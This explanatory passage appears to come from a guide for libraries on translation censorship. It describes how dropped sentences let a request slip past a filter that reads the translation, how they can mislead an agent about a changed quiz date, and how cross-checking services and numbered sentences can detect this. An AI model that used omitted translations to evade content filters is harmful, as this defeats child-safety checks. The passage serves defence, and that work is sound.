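Censoring a sentence hides its content from a filter that reads the translation, as would the dropped endings that Wallace and colleagues caused with a special phrase. If a child's message mentions a censored name and asks for a quiz answer in the same sentence, the translation may omit the whole request. The filter then can't catch it, which leaves only the second check, on the original message. That check caught 60 per cent of requests in the earlier example. A blank translation is easier to handle, if the library's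 software treats it as a failure rather than a harmless empty message.

Censorship can also mislead an agent. Suppose a partner library in China uses one of these websites to translate a letter that changes the date of the joint quiz. If the sentence with the new date also contains a censored name, the English version may omit the date. The sender can't read English well enough to notice, and the agent keeps the old date. The receiving library could ask partners to send the original as well and translate it with a service of its own choice.

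When comparing two translation services, the second should come from a company under different censorship laws, because two providers under the same laws may both remove the same sentence. The name of China's leader, for example, triggered censorship on all five websites. The comparison should first check the number of sentences, which is a quick test for missing text, and then whether the meaning agrees. Differences in length or sentence division will cause some false alarms, because a good translator may join two short sentences.

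Using a second service also gives another company access to the text. This hardly matters for public book reviews, but with a confidential letter it could cause the leak the library wants to avoid. The library could run an open model on its own computers for the second translation. A simpler check, adapted from the researchers' line of digits, is to put a number in each sentence and see whether every number appears in the translation. This can reveal a missing sentence but not a changed meaning, so a person should still review any important letter.
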